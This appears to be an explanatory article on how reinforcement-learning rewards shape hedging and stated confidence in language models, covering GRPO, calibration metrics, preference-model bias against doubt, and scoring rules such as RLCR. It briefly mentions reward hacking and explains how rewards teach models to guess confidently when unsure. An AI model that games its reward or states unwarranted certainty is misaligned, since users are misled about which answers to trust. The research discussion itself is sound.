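# Rewarding calibrated and specific hedging in language models trained by reinforcement learning

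## What calibrated and specific hedging means

A hedge is any expression that limits how strongly someone makes a claim. It can be a number ("70% likely") or ordinary words ("probably", "in most studies so far"). Hedging is calibrated when stated confidence matches how often the claims are true. For example, about 70% of the claims a speaker calls 70% likely should be true. A hedge is specific when it tells the reader which claim is uncertain, how uncertain it is, and why.

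Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, hedge in both forms and often in the wrong places. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made simple mistakes that included inventing facts and giving long hedging answers to simple questions. A model with both faults needs to hedge more where it is likely to be wrong and less on simple questions. Making it more or less cautious overall would reduce one fault but worsen the other. Developers shape this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, so it matters which hedges that training rewards.

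### Reinforcement learning in a few steps

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Reinforcement learning comes later and works on whole answers. The model produces several answers to a prompt, which differ because generation involves chance. A scorer, which may be a short program or another model, gives each answer a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts. The model is not shown what a good hedge looks like during this process. Hedges that raise the score become more common, while hedges that don't affect it may become more or less common.

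The simplest scorer is an answer key. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. This signal, called a correctness reward, does not depend on the confidence the model expresses, so "77, certainly" and "77, but that is a guess" both earn 1.

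Many prompts have no reference answer to compare a response with. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where a scorer has to judge clarity, completeness and helpfulness. For such prompts, developers use human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, had them rank the model's outputs on some 33,000 prompts, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer. The reward model's score then served as the reward. People preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. But this kind of reward also passes the contractors' likes and dislikes about hedging on to the model.

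Developers can combine the two. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. The preferences behind its helpfulness reward came from another language model, which judged each pair of answers four times. A language model that scores answers under written instructions is called a model grader. Because learned reward models are open to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better, the developers kept them away from the reasoning tasks and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. An answer key is much harder to exploit, but developers who want to reward hedging cannot check a good deal of it against one.

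A raw reward of 1 carries little information on an easy question, where nearly every answer earns it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets an "advantage", its standing within the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

*DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 answers. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The method is powerful when there is an answer key. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%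 during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version built with rule-based rewards alone.

The same arithmetic limits what a model can learn about hedging from GRPO. If two of the four right answers include "95% sure" and two include "55% sure", all four get an advantage of +1.73. Training can favor one hedge over the other only if the scorer gives them different scores.

### Calibration and discrimination

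Before developers can score a model's confidence, the model has to state it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and then its stated confidence, a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer was right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) formally defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence *c* it states, the answers given with that confidence have probability *c* of being right.

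The usual measure of distance from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues used ten), finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. Calculating it requires many answers, so calibration is a property of a model on a set of questions, not of a single answer. It can vary greatly between sets. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for its best guess and a probability, and found an ECE of 0.02 on trivia questions but 0.35 on questions that test for common misconceptions.

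A model can also reach a low ECE without helping readers decide which answers to check. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. Model A states 60% confidence every time. Model B is right on 90% of one half of the questions and 30% of the other half, and states 90% and 30% accordingly. Both have an ECE of zero, but only model B's confidence levels show a reader which half of the answers to distrust. Tian and colleagues note that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always states 50% also has a perfect ECE.

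Unlike model A, model B has discrimination, the ability to tell likely right answers from likely wrong ones. The Brier score reflects this ability. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) over all answers, and lower is better.

- Model A: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.
- Model B, stronger half: 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09.
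- Model B, weaker half: 0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21.
- Model B overall: the average of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15.

*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The two models differ only in resolution. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both, and the calibration penalty is zero for both. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level lies from the overall average. It is zero for model A, while each half of model B lies 0.3 from the average, which gives 0.3² = 0.09. Resolution is subtracted from the score, so model A scores 0.24 and model B scores 0.15. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability, which makes it a natural candidate for a reward.

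Researchers often measure discrimination alone with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. Model A always ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as a coin flip. Model B wins in about 66% of draws and ties in 31%, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

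AUROC and ECE miss opposite kinds of error. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model that inflates all of them by the same amount therefore keeps the same AUROC. Two altered versions of the models show what each measure misses.

| Model (60% of answers right) | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
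|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on one half, 30% on the other | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| B, ten points too high | 100% and 40% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| A, thirty points too high | 90% on everything | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A real example close to model A comes from Damani and colleagues, who compared several ways of estimating confidence in the answers of a model that was right on 63% of a set of multi-step factual questions. One was a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity as input. Its ECE was a respectable 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.55, and its Brier score of 0.24 was slightly worse than the 0.23 it would have scored by stating 63% on every question. Another method, which used the probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its own answer, had the highest AUROC in the comparison, 0.72, but a very poor ECE of 0.36.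 ECE and AUROC therefore rank these two methods in opposite orders.

All these measures compare confidence with actual accuracy (factual calibration), not with the model's own uncertainty (faithful calibration). They also require someone to mark each answer right or wrong.

### Three behaviours on one contested question

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and there is no agreed answer key. Hedging well on such a question involves stating a level of confidence, acknowledging the competing positions, and identifying what the disagreement depends on. A model can do any of these without the others. Whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment is a convenient test case because economists have studied it for decades without settling it.

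IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of minimum wages*, a review by the economist David Neumark, leans towards the view that minimum wages cause job losses. Of the 33 studies that an earlier survey judged most credible, 28 pointed to job losses. The older consensus was that a 10% rise in the minimum wage cuts teenage employment by 1% to 3%. By contrast, *Own-Wage Elasticity*, by Dube and Zipperer (2024), calls the effect on jobs fairly modest. In the median of 72 published studies, job losses cancel only about 13% of the potential earnings gains.

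The two summaries conflict less than they seem to. One counts how many findings point in each direction and the other measures their size, so a study that finds a small loss supports both. Still, some of the dispute is real and ongoing. Dube and Lindner (2024), in *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century*, reviewed the newer statistical methods, which track employment before and after a rise and compare it with places that had none. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, discussed the same family of methods and disputed the conclusion that they show little or no job loss.

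A model asked about all this might give a one-sided answer:

> No. Research shows that a higher minimum wage does not destroy jobs. Employers absorb the cost and workers take home more pay.

People also write this way. Neumark and Shirley open a paper on the evidence with a 2015 remark by the economist Paul Krugman that "there's just no evidence that raising the minimum wage costs jobs". Krugman went on, in the same sentence, to limit the claim to cases where the minimum wage starts as low as it is in modern America. Without that limit, his claim is the same as the sample answer. An answer that every increase destroys jobs would be one-sided in the same way.

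A second answer has a blanket disclaimer:

> This is a complex and much-debated topic. Economists hold different views, and the effects may depend on many factors. It is worth considering several perspectives before reaching a conclusion.

Every sentence in this passage is true, but would be just as true of rent control or import tariffs. Like model A, the passage may have about the right level of doubt on average, but the level is the same everywhere, so the reader cannot tell a firm claim from a shaky one. It also mentions that positions exist without saying what they are.

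A third answer has specific hedges:

> Moderate rises in the minimum wage probably reduce employment a little, mostly among teenagers and the least skilled. It is about 80% likely that a 10% rise in a US state lowers teenage employment there by less than 3%. Some economists find clear job losses among teenagers, but others, who compare neighbouring states, find almost none. They disagree mainly about whether a neighbouring state shows what would have happened without the rise, and how much power employers have to hold wages down. Past studies are a weak guide to the effects of very large rises.

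(The 80% is illustrative and doesn't come from a study.) If these three answers formed a GRPO group, training would move the model towards the one the scorer ranked highest. The scorer therefore needs a basis for ranking them, and that basis differs for each behaviour.

When a question has a known answer, a scorer can mark both the model's answer and its stated confidence. "What was the median estimate across the 72 published studies?" is such a question. The 80% claim names a group, a place and a size, but that precision doesn't make it checkable, because nobody can observe what teenage employment would have been without the rise. Economists have to estimate it, and the estimate depends on the choice of comparison states, which is part of what they disagree about.

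There is no answer key for acknowledging competing positions. A scorer can check that a position exists and that the answer describes it fairly, but cannot look up which positions belong in the answer or how much weight each should get. Even published summaries of the minimum wage research differ. Cato Institute's *Was Friedman Wrong about Minimum Wage*, from a libertarian think tank, gives its author's estimate that upward of 95% of published studies confirm job losses. Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*, from a think tank on the other side of the debate, puts the median effect at essentially zero in studies that cover broad groups of workers, not only teenagers. A scorer using a reference list drawn from one of these articles would mark the third answer differently from a scorer using a list drawn from the other.

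Explaining a disagreement means finding a crux, which is a sub-question that the parties answer differently and whose answer could change the conclusion. In the debate over whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, one crux is how much power employers have over wages. Textbook theory predicts that a higher minimum wage reduces employment in a competitive labour market, but the IZA World of Labor review explains that it can sometimes raise employment where employers can hold wages below the competitive level. Whether some workers get higher pay is not a crux, because both sides accept that they do. The parties do disagree about whether the policy reduces poverty, but that is not a crux either, because the answer would not change the conclusion about jobs.

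It might well change someone's view on whether to raise the minimum wage, which is a different question with different cruxes. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that people who disagree about such policies mostly share the same goals and differ over the predicted effects. The Cato Institute article counts hundreds of studies since then and finds that the political dispute has not narrowed. It also describes supporters who accept that some jobs may be lost and favour a rise anyway, so the employment effect is not a crux for them. A scorer therefore cannot grade a proposed crux without specifying the exact question and whose disagreement it concerns. Even then there is no answer key, so the reward has to come from a reference list that somebody wrote, from a model grader, or from people.

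## How correctness and preference rewards teach overconfidence

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of correctly guessing the year in which two countries signed a minor treaty. A correctness reward gives 1 for the right year and 0 for anything else, so a guess scores 0.1 on average. "I don't know" never matches the answer key, so it always scores 0. Guessing would have the higher average reward even if the chance of being right were one in a thousand.

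Under GRPO, this difference trains the model to guess. For example, in a group of 16 answers with one correct guess, five wrong guesses and ten "I don't know" answers, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The correct guess therefore has an advantage of +3.87, and each of the other 15 answers has −0.26. A wrong guess is penalized no more than "I don't know". Over many prompts, reinforcing lucky guesses makes the model abstain less often.

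A correctness reward ignores hedges, so it encourages a model to answer but does not directly influence the confidence the model states. Experiments are needed to show whether such training also makes models overconfident.

### The guessing incentive

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this incentive to explain why models keep producing plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. In one example, they asked an open DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

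Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This stage produces errors even if the text contains none. The proof uses the fact that a model's probabilities can also sort valid statements from invalid ones, by accepting those above a threshold. The model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in this sorting. A model can't reliably sort statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

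Later training could still teach the model to abstain on those questions. OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, uses this point to argue that hallucinations are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because developers tune their models to do well on tests that are scored like a correctness reward. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response. Whatever the model believes about the right answer, at least one candidate has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above the 0 that abstaining earns. The same is true for a model that can search the web when the search doesn't settle the question.

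Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score conversations from 1 to 10, and its instructions may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They argue that adding one more hallucination test would do little while the nine still reward guessing. They would rather change the existing tests by stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions.

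The theorem describes a test-taker that maximises its score. The paper includes no training experiment, so it does not show how far real training moves a model towards behaving this way. It also counts only benchmarks, not the rewards that laboratories use internally. But a correctness reward has the same form as the marking on those nine tests, so the argument applies unchanged to reinforcement learning.

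### What correctness training does to confidence

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) compared GRPO under a correctness reward with supervised fine-tuning, which shows a model the right option and raises that option's probability. The study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with both methods, on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and on labeling prompts as safe or unsafe. Each model trained on 500 examples of a task and was then tested on that task and on a related dataset it had not trained on.

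In this experiment, confidence means the probability that the model assigns to the decision token (the single letter or word that gives its final choice), not a number that the model writes. The results on CommonsenseQA for the smallest and largest models were as follows.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.7B | ECE, 1.7B | Accuracy, 8B | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.5% | 0.30 | 80.5% | 0.17 |
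| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 0.07 | 81.3% | 0.06 |
| GRPO, correctness reward | 73.7% | 0.24 | 83.8% | 0.15 |
| GRPO with the proposed fix | 73.7% | 0.16 | 82.4% | 0.11 |

Across all the datasets, the GRPO models were about 3% more accurate on average than the fine-tuned ones, but much worse calibrated. Their ECE was lower than that of the original models in every comparison, but their confidence was close to 100% for most answers both before and after training. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate. The small GRPO model was wrong on 26% of the CommonsenseQA questions and had an ECE of 0.24. Its ECE improved because it got more answers right, while its confidence hardly changed. In this case, the correctness reward preserved the models' existing overconfidence rather than creating it.

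To find out why training did not remove the overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from the original models and looked for moderately confident answers that reinforcement learning might strengthen. They found almost none. Depending on the model and the task, 94.6% to 99.9% of the answers had a decision token with a probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong.

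The researchers ran a second experiment to find the source of these extreme probabilities. They took a question on which a model had been nearly certain and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different option. In 92% to 100% of cases, the decision switched to the option that the borrowed reasoning supported, and its probability was again close to 1. This conflict should have lowered the probability if the decision token reflected the model's own assessment of the question. The token seems to reflect what the reasoning concluded, with almost no information about whether the reasoning is any good.

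This finding also complicates the comparison in the table, because the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, while the fine-tuned models learned to give only the decision. Some of the gap in calibration may therefore come from the reasoning rather than from reinforcement learning, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The proposed fix uses GRPO as usual for everything before the decision token and applies a second training signal at the decision token. This signal raises the probability of the chosen option if it was right, and pushes the probabilities towards an even spread over all the options if it was wrong. The fix cut the ECE of the GRPO models by up to 8.4 points and lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 points. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that the models had not trained on, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an ECE of 0.02, lower than with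 fine-tuning.

Even so, the fix builds in some overconfidence. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, is right 70% of the time, and cannot tell which of its answers are right. The second signal pulls the probability of the chosen option towards 100% when the answer is right and towards 50% when it is wrong, so the probability settles at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. With five options it would settle at 0.76. The signal aims for an even spread after a wrong answer because a stronger push could make the final choice contradict the reasoning before it. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which most questions put to an assistant do not have.

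### When GRPO distorts a good reward

A reward that depends on confidence does not guarantee calibration either, because the training algorithm can still cause miscalibration. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied questions whose outcomes are partly random, such as whether an experiment will succeed. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This reward is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but models trained on it with GRPO became extremely overconfident.

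The cause is the last step in the advantage formula, which divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, an event might happen 80% of the time, and a group might have only two answers, one stating 80% and the other 90%.

| What happens | How often | Reward for "80%" | Reward for "90%" | Advantage of "90%" without division | Advantage of "90%" with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | 80% | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.06 | +1 |
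| It does not occur | 20% | −1.61 | −2.30 | −0.35 | −1 |
| Average | | | | −0.02 | +0.6 |

Without the division, the bolder forecast usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and does worse on average. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size, so the bolder forecast wins because it gains more often than it loses. By the same calculation, 95% beats 90%, and 99% beats 95%. The effect is weaker with larger groups, but it still favours bolder forecasts and grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

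Bereket and Leskovec first confirmed this with 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. GRPO pushed the forecasts to 1%, the lowest number available, in every category with a true probability below one half, and to 99% in every category above it. The ECE was 0.24 with the division and 0.002 without it. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on data from real laboratory experiments to predict whether disrupting a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference in calibration.

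Two other common algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, were also well calibrated on both tasks. PPO compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out compares it with the average reward of the other answers in the group. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation. This kind of overconfidence is therefore easy to avoid, but developers have to know about it because standard GRPO includes the division. The result applies most directly to forecasts of random events, since the right answer to a mathematics problem does not change from one draw to the next.

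### Preference rewards and the penalty on doubt

A reward model scores the whole answer, including any hedges, so it can penalize expressions of doubt directly. Its training data already contain a bias against them. In the public preference datasets behind an early open reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, human raters chose texts with weakening phrases such as "I think" or "perhaps" 9% less often than plain texts. They showed no particular preference for phrases like "I'm certain", so the bias was more against doubt than in favour of certainty. The raters were comparing whole texts, and the hedged ones may have been worse in other ways, so the 9% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the phrases.

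In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor stated confidence when the answer stays the same. They made two copies of each answer from a standard test set for reward models, adding a random low confidence score (0 to 3) to one and a random high score (7 to 10) to the other. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. As expected, the language models showed a similar pattern. On CommonsenseQA, two models spread their stated confidence over a range of values before preference training, while the versions with preference training put most of it at the top of the scale.

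Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they gave the reward model further training, so that it would score high confidence above low on answers that people had preferred, and low above high on answers that people had rejected. On school mathematics problems this lowered the ECE of a Llama model by 6.4 points compared with ordinary PPO, and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

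reward = *q* + 2 × (*q* − average *q*) × (*s* − 0.5)

Here *q* is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, the average covers recent training, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence earns more if the answer scores above average and less if it scores below. Both methods reduced calibration error in the experiments. But the adjustment is linear in *s*, so a model that fully optimised it would state 100% confidence in any answer likely to beat the average and 0% in any other. Both methods also use preference as a stand-in for truth, and raters can prefer a wrong answer.

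More recent reward models have the same bias, and often more of it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one at the top of a leading reward-model benchmark. They started from an ordering that a reward model should follow if it is competent at the task:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ incorrect but hedged ≥ incorrect and direct

The hedged versions put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of the answer. Accuracy was how often a reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was smallest, at 9.4 points, for the old DeBERTa model, which was often close to chance anyway. It ranged from 22.6 to 30.6 points for the four newer models. On a multiple-choice version of the school mathematics problems, the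 benchmark leader scored a hedged correct answer above a direct incorrect one only 26.5% of the time. Training a language model against that score would tend to reward direct incorrect answers more than hedged correct ones.

The same reward model did even worse when both answers were wrong, ranking the hedged version first in 0.7% of cases on mathematics and at most 10% on the other three datasets. As an exception, one of the five reward models favoured hedged wrong answers on one dataset.

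The lower half of the ordering, which ranks hedged wrong answers above confident wrong ones, gives a model its only incentive to hedge. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, hedging lowers the reward by the gap between the two correct versions with probability *p*, and raises it by the gap between the two incorrect versions with probability 1 − *p*. If the gaps are equal, hedging raises the expected reward whenever *p* is below 50%. If the reward model also scores hedged wrong answers below confident wrong ones, hedging lowers the expected reward at any level of doubt. The ordering is thus a minimum requirement. It doesn't fix the sizes of the gaps, which determine how unsure a model must be before hedging raises its expected reward.

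To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues edited the vector, or list of numbers, that represents an answer just before the reward model computes its score. They averaged these vectors over hedged answers and over direct versions of the same answers, then used the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. From the vector for each new answer, they subtracted the part that lay along this direction. The method requires no retraining, and the five reward models' average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

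After the correction, the penalty on hedged correct answers almost disappeared, ending between −3.6 and +1.8 points. Scoring of wrong answers improved less, with the hedged version scoring above the direct one in 44% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and dataset (the ideal is 100%). The correction mostly makes a reward model's scores insensitive to hedging. There was some sign that the scoring also became more selective, because the corrected models usually scored direct answers higher on questions whose answers they could rank correctly, and scored hedges more favourably on the others.

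Removing a direction can also make a reward model worse. In a related test with labels of low, medium and high confidence, the full correction raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the benchmark leader. The higher scores that the leader gave to high confidence already carried some information about which answers were right. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so the effect on an assistant's hedging is unknown. Their test phrase is also a blanket hedge, and a reward model that penalises it might score a specific hedge differently.

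### How often leading models guess in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built a benchmark that removes the reward for guessing. The paper that introduced it, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the same diagnosis as Kalai and colleagues: most benchmarks favour guessing over abstaining, which reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training. The questions are factual and cover six areas, including law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts from it, and declining to answer does neither. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate":

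hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly. In December 2026, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%. At the other extreme among leading models, the firm reported 59% in November for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting.

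A model can have a low hallucination rate without being good, since one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score, 67, and answered 79% of questions correctly. The 12-point difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57% (12% out of the 21% it did not get right), so even the model that knows the most usually guesses wrong rather than declining when it does not know the answer. Its users encounter few such questions, but they get little warning when they do.

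Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate was later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this does not necessarily mean that the newer model guesses more, because in October, between the two measurements, the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

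## Rewarding a stated probability with a scoring rule

AA-Omniscience subtracts the same amount for every wrong answer, whether the model presented it as a guess or a certainty. A calibration reward also depends on the stated confidence, so a wrong answer loses fewer points at 20% confidence than at 95%. Some formulas for this reward look reasonable but train a model to exaggerate its confidence.

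### Why squaring the error rewards honesty

A model penalized by the distance between its stated confidence and the outcome would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong. Let *p* be the probability that its answer is right and *q* the confidence it states. The penalty is 1 − *q* after a right answer and *q* after a wrong one. If *p* is 0.7, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but stating 100% gives only 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

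The Brier score squares the distance. The average penalty is then

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model's reported probability *q* affects the expected Brier penalty only through the term (*q* − *p*)², which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule. When *p* is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report of 70% and 0.30 for a claim of certainty.

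The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln *q* after a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) after a wrong one. The average penalty is lowest where its slope, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/*q*, is zero, which again means *q* = *p*. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score when the stated probability is near 0 or 1. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 100% confidence, the penalties are 1 and infinity.

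A written answer is either right or wrong, but Damani and colleagues point out that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be unsure which it is. Training scores one answer at a time, and stating a higher confidence raises the reward if the answer is right and lowers it if the answer is wrong. If a model can't tell a set of its answers apart and 70% of them are right, its average reward is highest when it states 70% confidence in each.

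### Adding the correctness reward

The Brier score alone is a poor reward, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore added it to the correctness reward, in a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

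A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². Subtracting the average Brier penalty from *p* gives the expected reward:

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

Whatever answer the model gives, it maximizes its expected reward by stating *q* = *p*, which earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove the same result for other proper rules if the bonus for a right answer is at least as large as the biggest gap between the rule's penalties for right and wrong answers at the same confidence. For the Brier score, this gap is (1 − *q*)² − *q*² = 1 − 2*q*, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, the gap has no limit, so no fixed bonus is enough.

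For the model with a 10% chance of guessing the year of a treaty correctly, a correctness reward averages 0.1 whatever confidence the model states. Under RLCR, the guess averages 0.01 if the model states 10% and −0.63 if it states 90%. Answering "I don't know" with 0% confidence earns 0, slightly less than the guess stated at 10%. RLCR therefore teaches the model to label a guess as a guess rather than to abstain, and a reader can then decide whether to use it.

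The square also changes how much reward the model gains by improving on a question. Raising its chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected correctness reward but only 0.0075 to the expected RLCR reward. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.05 to the correctness reward and 0.0925 to the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore gives a weaker incentive than a correctness reward to improve on questions the model rarely gets right, and a stronger one on questions it nearly always gets right.

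The average RLCR reward over many questions is accuracy minus the Brier score. Model A from the earlier example, which states 60% on everything, receives 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. Model B, which states 90% or 30%, receives 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. The two are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, so model B's higher reward comes entirely from its better discrimination. If model A stated 90% on everything, it would receive only 0.27.

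### The same reward from penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues approached the problem through exam scoring. Their proposal gives the test-taker a threshold *t*, and scores a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

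This is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*, so the best policy is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

A single threshold teaches a model little about its confidence beyond whether an answer falls above or below it. Damani and colleagues tested a similar scheme that gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so abstaining was the better choice when the chance of being right was below 50%. When they then made the model answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31 on questions like those it had trained on, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

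In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew a random threshold for each training question and stated it and the penalty in the prompt. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they trained learned to abstain more, but at about the same rate whatever the threshold. It declined some questions at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty, and its accuracy there was often lower than that of a model trained on correctness alone. The researchers attribute this to noise that the changing thresholds add to training.

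Their solution was to take the threshold out of the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence *q*. A fixed rule then keeps the answer if *q* is at least *t*, and replaces it with "I don't know" if not. Since the rule needs only *q*, the scorer can work out the result at every threshold and average them. Wu and colleagues first rescale the scores by 2(1 − *t*), which keeps the penalties from growing without limit. A right answer is then worth 2(1 − *t*) and a wrong one −2*t*. The rule keeps the answer at thresholds from 0 to *q*, so the averages are

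- right answer: ∫₀^*q* 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 2*q* − *q*² = 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- wrong answer: −∫₀^*q* 2*t* d*t* = −*q*²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards.

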